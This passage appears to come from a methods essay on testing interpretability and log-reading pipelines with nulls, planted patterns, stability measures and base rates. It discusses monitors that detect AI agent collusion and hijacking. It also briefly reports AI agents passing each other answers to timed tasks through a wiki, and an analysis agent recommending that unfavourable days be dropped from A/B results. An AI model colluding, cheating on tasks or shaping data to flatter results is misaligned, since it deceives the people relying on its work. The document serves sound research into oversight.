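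In an invented example, a pipeline scores four features on two random draws of example passages.

| Feature | Draw 1 | Draw 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.5 |

With $k$ conditions, the usual estimate of the ICC is $(M_B - M_W)/(M_B + (k-1)M_W)$, where $M_B$ is $k$ times the variance of the features' averages and $M_W$ is the average variance within a feature. The averages are 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, so $M_B = 2 \times 0.0267 = 0.053$. Each feature's two scores differ by 0.2, so $M_W = 0.02$. The ICC is $0.033/0.073 \approx 0.45$, which is poor, although the average score is 0.6 in both draws. The estimate is negative when $M_W$ is larger than $M_B$.

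Researchers often pick out the highest-scoring features for further study, so they need to know whether the same ones would come top again. The top-$k$ Jaccard overlap of two lists $A$ and $B$ is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. Some overlap occurs by luck, so the lift divides the observed overlap by roughly what two random lists from $N$ features would give:

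$$J_k = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad \text{lift} = J_k \Big/ \frac{k}{2N-k}.$$

In the example, the top two features are A and B in the first draw and A and C in the second. The overlap between these pairs is 1/3, and the overlap expected by chance is also $2/(8-2) = 1/3$. The lift is therefore 1, which means the top two features are no more repeatable than a random choice.

Variance decomposition covers several changes at once. It treats each score as a sum of independent effects,

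$$s = \mu + \alpha_{\text{feature}} + \beta_{\text{corpus}} + \gamma_{\text{draw}} + \delta_{\text{explainer}} + \dots,$$

estimates the variance of each effect, and reports it as a share of the total. A large share for "corpus" means that two researchers could get different scores just by using different texts.

### Unstable scores for SAE features

In July 2026, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* applied all three measures to auto-interpretability scores for SAEs on two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. Each experiment used up to about 270 features. The researchers varied four pipeline choices: the corpus (four kinds of text), the random draw of example passages (five draws), the model that wrote the descriptions (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini), and the wording of each description (the original and three paraphrases). Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

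They used four scores: simulation (OpenAI's original correlation score), detection, fuzzing and purity. Purity measures whether the passages that activate the feature most are the ones that express the described concept. The table gives the ICC for Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
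| Example passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Describing model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Paraphrasing hardly affected simulation and detection scores. Gemini Flash scored paraphrases it had written, which could have made them look more alike, but the values were still 0.80 and 0.87 when GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases for Pythia. But redrawing the examples made simulation scores useless for comparing features. One reason may be that the printed prompt asks for one number per passage instead of one per token, so each correlation probably rests on few points.

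The researchers also compared three SAE architectures. The architecture accounted for 15 per cent of the variance in detection scores on Apertus, and at most 3 per cent in the other seven combinations of score and model. The choice of corpus accounted for more in all eight, from 23 to 60 per cent. The paper's text and table give slightly different percentages, but the ranking is the same. These shares add up to about 100 per cent without including differences between features, so they show how the architecture compares with the pipeline choices, but not how much of a score depends on the feature itself. Even so, if two papers use different texts, a difference between their scores is poor evidence that one architecture is better.

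These problems barely showed in the average scores. On Apertus, the average detection score stayed between 0.599 and 0.604 over the five draws, yet the ICC was 0.07 and the lift for the top ten features was 0.99, so two draws would typically share less than one of their top ten features. Under paraphrase, the same score had a lift of about 44, so about nine of the top ten features stayed the same.

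Part of the reason is that the detection score is coarse. With ten passages that activate the feature and ten that don't, one changed answer moves the score by 0.05, about the standard deviation between features, so most of the "top ten" are tied with many others. More passages per feature would probably help.

Simulation had a different problem. Its average score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws on Pythia. The averages on Apertus were very similar and came in the same order, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times. Something in the procedure probably shifted the scores of all features together, perhaps a random seed that picked the same positions from both pools. Such a shift lowers the ICC but doesn't change how features rank within each draw. The lift was still below 1 on both models, so something else made the rankings unstable.

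Similar descriptions can get very different scores, so comparing the descriptions themselves doesn't work as a quicker check of stability. One Pythia feature got nearly the same description in all five draws ("Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions"), but its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The variation came from the passages used for scoring, so comparing descriptions could not detect it. The similarity measure also gave high values to very different descriptions. Another feature's descriptions ranged from passive constructions to assembly language, but their average similarity was 0.81 on a scale where 1 means identical.

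The researchers recommend redrawing the examples first, because it takes little effort and often changes the scores most. They suggest treating a score with caution if its ICC is below 0.5 or its lift is below 2.

### SAEs trained with different seeds

An SAE's features also depend on the seed used to train it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, so that only the initial weights differed. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

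By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 features trained on Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent of their features, and two with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Even when Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of one SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

Features that appeared with only one seed had lower description scores on average, but some scored very well. One responds to abbreviated country names in the citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.87. The closest available partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A good description therefore doesn't show that another SAE would contain the same feature.

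More training data makes SAE features more stable, up to a point. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of closely matching features rose from 2 per cent with 5 million tokens to 29 per cent with 50 million. With 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million-token SAE, so an SAE can reconstruct activations well long before its features become stable.

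Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, published in June, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. If $e_i$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$ and $e_j^{(k)}$ are those of the $k$-th of the other 95 SAEs, the reappearance rate is

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\,\#\Big\{k : \max_j \cos\big(e_i, e_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

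The average rate was about 0.75. About 52 per cent of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5 per cent. These results look better than those of Paulo and Belrose, but the SAEs were smaller, the model was different and only the decoder vectors had to match. About 8 per cent of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens of training.

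Removing the unstable features harmed the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable features, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words. Their instability still matters to someone looking for a rare behaviour, who may be most interested in features that seldom activate.

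Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable features are different descriptions of the same thing. If a network represents a position on a map, one SAE might describe it with a north–south axis and an east–west axis, and another with two diagonals. Comparing the axes one by one would make the features look unstable, even though both pairs of axes span the same subspace.

One experiment tested this idea on artificial activations in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the true features had unrelated directions, while another 20 all lay in one plane. The 80 reappeared with nearly every seed, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

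In GPT-2 itself, the subspace that best fitted one SAE's unstable features also fitted those of the other SAEs well. Some overlap is expected, because the unstable features effectively spread over about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, and any two subspaces that large must overlap. Better evidence comes from a classifier that Gerasimov and colleagues trained to recognise one SAE's unstable features from their directions. It did almost as well on another SAE, with an F1 of around 0.7. They don't claim that every unstable feature arises in this way.

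Stability alone is also a poor reason to choose an SAE. A plain ReLU SAE had only 0.3 per cent unstable features, but it explained less of the variance than the main design at similar sparsity (83 per cent compared with 89 per cent).

### Circuits

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested whether a circuit search finds the same circuit when repeated. They ran the search on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, using the indirect object, greater-than and subject-verb agreement tasks. The search scores each connection by its estimated effect on the answer, averages the scores over many sentences and keeps the highest-scoring connections.

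The main test used the bootstrap, which makes a new dataset by drawing sentences from the original with replacement. Across 100 such datasets per case, pairs of circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56. Paraphrasing the prompts gave a higher overlap, 0.80, but that test left out the verb task, so the two averages don't cover the same tasks.

Some of the variation is real. Méloux and colleagues also measured the effect of every connection in GPT-2 small exactly, without the usual gradient approximation, and the effect still varied from sentence to sentence. Its standard deviation was often close to half the average, while with the approximation it was often larger than the average.

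Choices within the method mattered even more. On the greater-than task with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one setting found a circuit of 28 connections and another found a circuit of 10. They shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086. The difference in size explains part of this, since circuits of 10 and 28 connections can't overlap by more than 0.36. Yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model on almost the same share of inputs, 19 and 20 per cent, so testing their performance would not have revealed how much they differed.

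Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap datasets is above 0.8, and their own average is well below that.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that a better way of scoring connections makes circuits as stable or more stable when the sentences change. But sentences with different wording gave different circuits. They gave GPT-2 small 1,000 sentences for the verb task, written to several templates, and found a circuit for each sentence. The templates fell into two groups, and the circuits overlapped a lot within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also differed between templates on the other tasks and in Pythia-160M.

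Here the instability is informative, because the model apparently has more than one way of doing what people regard as one task. The high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found under paraphrase may not contradict this. They averaged over whole datasets, and an average over many templates can be stable even if no single template uses the averaged circuit. If a paraphrase changes the circuit, experimenters should search each template separately before blaming the method.

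### Text labels and data analysis

Researchers increasingly use language models to label texts, for example as polite or hateful, and then run statistics on the labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) measures how much the choice of model and prompt can determine the conclusion. An analyst free to choose both could reach a wrong conclusion in 96.3 per cent of cases and a correct one in 98.9 per cent, so both were possible in nearly every case. When the choice was restricted to the best models, a wrong conclusion was possible in 66.5 per cent of cases. These figures show what an analyst could find by searching through models and prompts. An analyst who picks one reasonable combination in advance will go wrong much less often.

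Whole analyses also vary between runs. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) gave AI agents a dataset, a hypothesis and a definition of the quantity to estimate, and varied the model and the framing of the prompt. On each of the three datasets tested, independent runs often reached opposite conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis.

Such a reversal can come from an ambiguous question rather than a mistake. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (November 2026) reported on 150 agents, 100 running on Claude Sonnet and 50 on Claude Opus, that analysed the same stock exchange data. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew by 6.1 per cent a year, while agents that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6 per cent. Both can be right if the average price of a traded share rose. For each hypothesis, the researchers identified the choice that best explained the spread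 of results, which accounted for up to 95 per cent of the variance. Grouping results by such choices is therefore more useful than averaging them.

Other changes should not affect the conclusions. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found that giving agents different personas was enough to make them draw different, often opposite, conclusions from the same data, in line with the personas' beliefs. On a dataset about immigration that 42 human teams had also analysed, the agents reproduced 72 per cent of the gap between human analysts of different ideologies.

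Miao and colleagues propose reporting an m-value, the probability that a plausible analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having agents carry out many analyses. If only 3 in 100 analyses gave a result that extreme, for example, the analyst may have chosen a flattering analysis. An m-value near 1 is less informative, since the agents may all have overlooked the same alternatives.

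There is evidence that AI agents share analytic habits. *When AI Analysts Disagree* found that 87 per cent of the Sonnet agents measured market efficiency by autocorrelation, while every Opus agent used variance ratios. Someone who ran only Opus would have seen every agent choose the same method and might have concluded that it was the only sensible one. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compared how Codex, Claude Code and human analysts studied one social science question. It lists 32 analytic decisions that some of the humans made and neither agent ever did. The agents also favoured some methods that were rare among the humans, such as plain linear regression, which Codex used in 84 per cent of its statistical models and Claude Code in 60 per cent.

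### Why a stable reading can be false

Suppose each run of a pipeline rates the evidence for a claim. The rating from run $r$ can be written as

$$y_r = t + b + e_r,$$

where $t$ is what the log supports, $b$ is a bias that all the runs share and $e_r$ is the accident of a single run. Repeating the run shows how large $e_r$ is, and averaging many runs removes it. Neither does anything about $b$, because the bias is the same every time.

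For a language model, $b$ includes all its prior expectations, such as that coders usually follow plans. When Qwen misidentified an injected concept, it tended to answer "apple", an extreme case of a consistent reading that depended little on the input.

Two runs can also agree often simply because the pipeline gives the same answer most of the time. If it reports coordination in 90 per cent of runs whatever the log contains, two runs will agree $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82$ per cent of the time. The ICC, calculated over many logs, would reveal this fault because it would be near zero when the ratings don't depend on the log. But it wouldn't reveal that a pipeline reports coordination whenever certain file names appear in the log.

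A null reveals both faults. Since $t$ is zero on a null, the average rating estimates $b$. This estimate applies to the real log only if the null would create the same expectations, so the null should have the same roles, file names and kind of task as the real log.

1. Choose the changes that shouldn't matter, such as five seeds with each of two wordings of the prompt.
2. Run all ten versions on the real log and count how many report the claim.
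3. Do exactly the same with each null.
4. Compare the real count with the null counts, using the Monte Carlo formula.

The test should count the runs that make the claim, because measuring only agreement between runs would treat ten correct answers of "no pattern" as a fault. Ten runs per log is a reasonable start, since 5 to 10 runs were usually enough in the tests of GPT-5.2-Codex as a data analyst.

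In an invented example, the claim is that the coder responds to the planner, and 19 nulls pair the coder with planners from other runs. The first pipeline makes the claim in 9 of 10 repeats on the real log, but it also does so in 9 or 10 repeats on 15 of the nulls, so $p = (1+15)/20 = 0.8$. A second pipeline is less stable but gives much better evidence. It makes the claim in only 7 of 10 repeats on the real log, but in no more than 3 on any null, so $p = 1/20 = 0.05$.

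Gerasimov and colleagues ran a test of this kind on SAEs by training them with different seeds on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few features were stable over a wide range of similarity thresholds, whereas the trained GPT-2 kept a large stable group. Descriptions of the random network's features could still get high detection scores, so stability showed a difference that the descriptions didn't. A language model that reads logs might not show the same contrast, because every run starts from the same trained weights and so has the same learned biases, whereas each new SAE starts from fresh random weights.

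## Combining the tests into a verdict and reporting it

The probability that a positive report is true depends on the pipeline's false positive rate, its detection rate, and how common the structure is.

### From claim to verdict

In an invented example, a company runs teams of AI agents that write code and review one another's changes. A pipeline reads the telemetry of each run and sometimes reports that the agents are colluding. The company first turns this report into a claim that it could disprove from a log: two agents approve each other's faulty changes more often than the other reviewers of those changes do.

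The experimenter makes null logs by shuffling the reviewers' names among the reviews of each change and removing names and sign-offs from all comments. They plant collusion by writing code that makes two agents approve each other's faulty changes. There are 100 logs of each kind, and the pipeline reads every log twice.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion reported in scrambled logs | 20 of 100 | 13–29% |
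| Collusion reported in planted logs | 80 of 100 | 71–87% |
| Both runs give the same answer | 180 of 200 | 85–93% |

Suppose that agents really collude in one run in five. If $\pi$ is this base rate, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a positive report is true:

$$P(\text{collusion} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.2} = 0.5.$$

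In 100 real runs, the pipeline would report collusion in 16 of the 20 runs that have it and 16 of the 80 that don't, so half of its reports would be wrong. Perfect detection would hardly help, because there would be 20 true reports and still 16 false ones, so only 56 per cent would be correct.

Running the pipeline twice and counting only the logs where both runs report collusion doesn't help much either. Suppose the runs make the same number of reports but disagree on 10 planted logs and 10 scrambled ones. Both then report collusion in 75 planted logs and 15 scrambled ones, and the chance that a report made by both runs is true is also 56 per cent. It would be 80 per cent if the runs made their errors independently, but the second run mostly repeats the first run's errors.

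The experimenter therefore reads the 20 false reports and finds that most of them cite agents praising each other's work. A new prompt requires the pipeline to name the faulty changes and their approvers. On fresh logs, it reports collusion in 5 of 100 scrambled logs and still in 80 of 100 planted ones. Now 16 true reports come with only 4 false ones:

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.05} = 0.8.$$

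Five false reports in 100 logs are compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 11 per cent, so the 80 per cent could be as low as 64 or as high as 90. That is good enough for using the pipeline to decide which runs a person should read first, but not for shutting down an agent based on its report alone.

### Where the base rate comes from

Nobody usually knows how often agents collude. If the two error rates carry over to real logs, the share $r$ of real logs that the pipeline flags gives an estimate:

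$$\pi = \frac{r-f}{d-f}.$$

If the improved pipeline flags 20 per cent of real logs, the estimated base rate is $(0.20-0.05)/(0.80-0.05) = 0.2$. If it flags 5 per cent, the estimate is zero, because false positives alone would produce that many flags.

Rare events make the problem much worse. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a real detector that ranked attacked runs above harmless ones 88 per cent of the time. When 2 per cent of runs were attacked and the threshold was set to catch 80 per cent of those attacks, only 7.6 per cent of the detector's alerts were correct, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. These figures imply a false positive rate of about 20 per cent, the same as for the first version of the invented pipeline.

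*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict unethical actions, calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25 per cent of cases and at least 70 per cent of its alerts are correct. At the benchmark's assumed base rate of 8 per cent, a monitor that misses 25 per cent of cases meets the second condition only if its false positive rate is at most about 2.8 per cent. The 8 per cent is the rate of malicious requests from users, used as a stand-in for the rate of bad behaviour by models.

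The false positive rate also depends on which innocent cases the experimenter includes. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested collusion detectors on simulated committees of Qwen3-14B agents. They rebuilt a published detector called AcMAS, which flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. It flagged 88 per cent of colluders and 19 per cent of ordinary agents, but 85 per cent of agents that had received the same instruction to collude and refused. If one agent in five colludes and the rest are ordinary, 54 per cent of the flags are correct. If the rest have all refused the instruction, only 21 per cent are correct, compared with 20 per cent if agents were picked at random.

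Mohsin and Rahman also tested a rule that only looked for votes for the colluders' option. After the vote, it separated successful collusion from innocent cases almost perfectly (an area under the ROC curve of 0.990), but before the vote it had no votes to use. A classifier that used only message length, speaking position, number of messages and committee size scored 0.883 at separating colluders from ordinary agents, but 0.542, close to chance, at separating them from agents that had refused to collude. A collusion pipeline should therefore have to beat simple counts, and the innocent cases should include agents that refuse to collude.

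### A false finding in a real log

In mid-2026, thousands of AI agents that described themselves as OpenAI models used a small German wiki to pass one another answers to timed research tasks. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, tested the wiki's edit log for coordination by counting the pairs of edits that two different agents made to the same page within a short time. Murtuza compared this count with a null distribution produced by shuffling the agents' names.

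The first result was p ≈ 0.0005, or 1/2,001, the smallest value that 2,000 shuffles allow. But the code had already thrown out every pair by a single agent, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs counted in the real data and shuffling could only lower the count. The test would have given the same p-value for almost any log. Murtuza noticed the mistake only because the observed count equaled the total number of pairs.

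The corrected test listed the pairs without regard to who made the edits. In 88.55 per cent of the 27,162 pairs, the edits came from different agents, a significantly lower share than in the shuffled data (two-sided p ≈ 0.001), so the sign of the effect had reversed. Murtuza attributes this to agents that edited the same page several times in a row.

The agents may still have been cooperating, and Murtuza doesn't claim otherwise. About 32 per cent of revisions contained the vocabulary the agents used to pass messages, such as "relay" and "cohort". Shuffling the names breaks up each agent's editing sessions as well as any coordination, and the sessions dominated the result. A null that moved whole sessions in time would be a better test of coordination.

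The same analysis also missed a lot at first. It matched none of 5,217 deletions to the edits around them because page names differed between two files. After that was fixed, it matched 3,969. A search for ordinary words for communication found only 33 messages between agents. Murtuza then read samples of the edits, added the agents' own vocabulary to the search, and found 4,320. Planting a few known messages and deletions would have exposed both faults early.

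### What each pattern of results suggests

| Result | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Positive on nulls | The prompt presupposes a pattern, the scorer is lenient, or the null still contains the structure | Read the false reports, check the null for leaks, and retest on fresh nulls |
| Blind to planted structure | An earlier stage lost the evidence, or the planted pattern is too weak for anyone to find | Look for the pattern with an ordinary statistical test, first in the full record and then in the shortened one |
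| Unstable | The evidence is borderline, the examples are too few, or the question has several meanings | Group the readings by the choices behind them, and add examples or narrow the question |
| Stable on nulls too | All runs share a bias, such as a default answer or a response to file names | Remove names and other cues, or change the reader; more runs won't help |
| Passes everything | The pipeline finds this structure, or the tests were too easy | Use harder nulls and weaker planted patterns, then look for other readings that fit |

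If a pipeline misses planted patterns and also gives different answers on different runs, it makes sense to fix the misses first. When the shortened record no longer contains the evidence, the answers will be guesses that vary from run to run, and a better prompt won't bring the evidence back.

### What no null can catch

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of failure:

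- Estimation error, where the explanation varies with the seed, the data or the settings, or the analyst hasn't corrected for multiple tests.
- Misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. A pipeline that can answer only "collusion" or "no collusion" has no good answer for agents that bargain openly.
- Non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
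- A mismatch between the measurement and the claim. The rebuilt AcMAS mostly detects that an agent received an instruction, while the claim is that the agent is colluding.

Repeated runs and statistical corrections deal with estimation error, a poor fit reveals misspecification, and well-chosen nulls detect many mismatches. But non-identifiability can remain even after all of these tests.

The paper illustrates this with a tiny network whose input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal units copy the input, so $A = X$ and $B = X$. The output is $Y = A \text{ or } B$, which is 1 if either unit is 1, so it always equals the input. To find the circuit responsible, a researcher proposes a set of units, sets the others to 0, and checks whether the output stays the same.

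Three answers pass: $A$ alone, $B$ alone, and both together. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the pair but leaves $A$ and $B$ tied, because the network is symmetrical. Comparing against a null doesn't help, since all three circuits reproduce the output perfectly and would outperform a network that doesn't compute it. Repeating the search doesn't help either, because a program that always breaks ties in favour of $A$ will return $A$ every time.

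The remedy is to set the units to values they wouldn't otherwise have. Each circuit then implies its own prediction, in which changing a unit outside the circuit has no effect.

| Test | Real output | $A$ alone | $B$ alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X=0$, nothing changed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $X=1$, nothing changed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X=0$, $A$ set to 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| $X=0$, $B$ set to 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 |

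Only the circuit with both units is right every time. Without the last two tests, the researcher should report all three candidates. In this example we know which interventions to try, but in a large network, where a backup path may operate only in some contexts, finding the right interventions is an unsolved problem.

Agent logs have the same ambiguity. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) uses a dataset in which agents judge each other's work without any instruction to collude. At least one agent counted as colluding in 229 of 480 rounds, but Claude Sonnet 5 found stated reasoning about collusion in only 2 of them. The paper leaves open whether the agents colluded deliberately or just judged badly.

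If an experimenter hides the authors' names, agents with a private deal should start rejecting bad work, while poor judges should go on accepting it. But agents that have a deal and also judge poorly would go on accepting it too, just as $Y$ stays at 1 when the input is 1 and only $A$ is switched off. So the experimenter also needs the opposite test, which keeps the names and points out the faults. Agents that still accept the work probably have a reason other than missing its faults.

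### What to report

1. State the claim as it stood before the test, and what result would have contradicted it. If the claim is causal, say so. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims about neural networks, also asks researchers to list the assumptions behind the claim, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if they were false.
2. Describe each null, including what it keeps, what it removes and how many versions there were.
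3. Give the number of runs per log, with the model's version, settings and dates. Count the abandoned prompts and pilot runs too.
4. Report every outcome. Barez and colleagues recommend five measures for claims about a network's mechanisms: whether importance scores match real effects, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, stability, causal tests, and usefulness to people. They want researchers to publish all five and not just the favourable ones.
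5. Give the size of the effect over the null, with an interval. For a detector, add the chance that a positive report is true at a stated base rate.
6. Define the scope, including the kinds of case that nobody tested and the rival explanations that remain.

Mohsin and Rahman illustrate the fourth rule. When they removed the instruction to collude from the agents' context, their best probe's score for separating colluders from agents that had refused fell from 1.00 to 0.61. Before repeating this in three other settings, they publicly committed to requiring that the score fall to 0.75 or below. It fell to 0.746 on a code-review task, 0.774 with Qwen3-32B and 0.797 with Mistral-Small-24B. They reported the last two as only partial replications, although the drop was large in every case.

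For the invented pipeline, a short report might read as follows.

> The pipeline reported mutual approval of faulty changes in 5 of 100 logs with shuffled reviewer names and in 80 of 100 logs with planted collusion. We tried 14 prompts on other logs and settled on the last one before running this test. If agents collude in one run in five, about 80 per cent of positive reports are true (64 to 90 per cent, allowing only for uncertainty in the false positive rate). We did not test agents that refuse to collude. We cannot tell from the logs whether agents made a private deal or used poor judgement.

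### Cost and the order of the tests

Testing the first prompt took 400 runs of the pipeline, and each new prompt needs additional runs. An experimenter can avoid most of them by starting with small tests that a bad pipeline is likely to fail.

1. Run the pipeline on ten nulls that look like ordinary logs. If its true false positive rate were 5 per cent, four or more false reports would occur only about once in a thousand times, so a pipeline that makes four needs repair.
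2. Run it on ten logs with a strong planted pattern. If it misses most of them, find the stage that loses the evidence.
3. Repeat a few real logs and a few nulls, five times each.
4. Fix the pipeline and run the full sets of fresh nulls and planted cases.
5. Try harder nulls and interventions if somebody will act on the result.

Showing that a pipeline has a low false positive rate takes many nulls. Even if the pipeline makes no false reports, it takes 59 nulls to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 5 per cent, and 299 to show that it is below 1 per cent.

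Researchers disagree about how much work these tests require. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that they needn't take many resources, partly because analysts can reuse recorded activations. Barez and colleagues warn that measuring all five of their dimensions could be impractical in large studies. Both can be right, since the five dimensions include studies with people, while a basic null test needs only more computation. Rewolinski and colleagues, who ran an agent 200 times per dataset for their Yes and Overlap checks, say they relied largely on one null and one agent because of cost. They suggest developing rules for stopping early.

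Fa and Culjak point out that an agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort can try to refute it just as easily, so researchers have less excuse for skipping that step.

### Tuning a pipeline until it passes

Suppose a pipeline's actual false positive rate is 20 per cent, and it passes if it makes at most one false report on 20 nulls. It has about a 7 per cent chance of passing by luck. An analyst who tries 20 equally bad prompts, each on its own set of nulls, has a 76 per cent chance of finding at least one that passes. If a prompt that passed is tested on 20 new nulls, its chance of passing is again only 7 per cent.

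Besides the prompt, an analyst can tune many other things, and *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists the model version, seed, tools, number of agents and rule for excluding runs among them. AI assistants can make the problem worse. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff compare versions of a product. In a number of sessions, it recommended dropping the days with unfavourable results.

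Fixing bugs can also bias a result. Murtuza treated every unexplained zero as a bug to investigate, and was right. But an analyst who checks only disappointing results will fix errors that hide a pattern but miss errors that create a false one, so surprisingly strong results need the same scrutiny.

To guard against p-hacking, researchers usually publish their analysis plan before they see the results, which is called preregistration. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that this fails for language models, because a researcher can run a released model in private, find a prompt that works and then register it. The result looks reproducible because anyone who reruns that prompt may get it too. The paper proposes registering the analysis for a model that doesn't exist yet. This prevents private tuning, but if the result then disappears, nobody can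 be sure whether it was false or the new model processes logs differently. For a pipeline, it is simpler to have somebody else prepare the final nulls and planted cases and keep the answer key.

### Exploratory work

Some researchers would exempt exploratory work from these tests. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) describes such work as a search, without a fixed hypothesis, for new questions that later research can test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also excludes exploratory work from its framework. A null has to match a claim, and someone reading a log for the first time has no claim yet. The people who exposed the agents' wiki did so mainly by reading and quoting posts, and requiring p-values might only have delayed them.

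The exemption is reasonable for a single reading if its author presents it as a lead, but much less reasonable for the pipeline that produced it. Buja and colleagues' Rorschach protocol measures how often a reader finds something in null data, and nobody has to specify a claim first. A team that follows up leads needs to know this rate, because a pipeline can produce thousands of leads in a day and each may take a person hours to check.

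The acceptable error rate depends on the use. If collusion occurs in one log in five, a pipeline whose reports are right half the time is useful for choosing which logs to read. The same error rate is a problem when somebody presents one of those reports as a finding without testing it on fresh logs.
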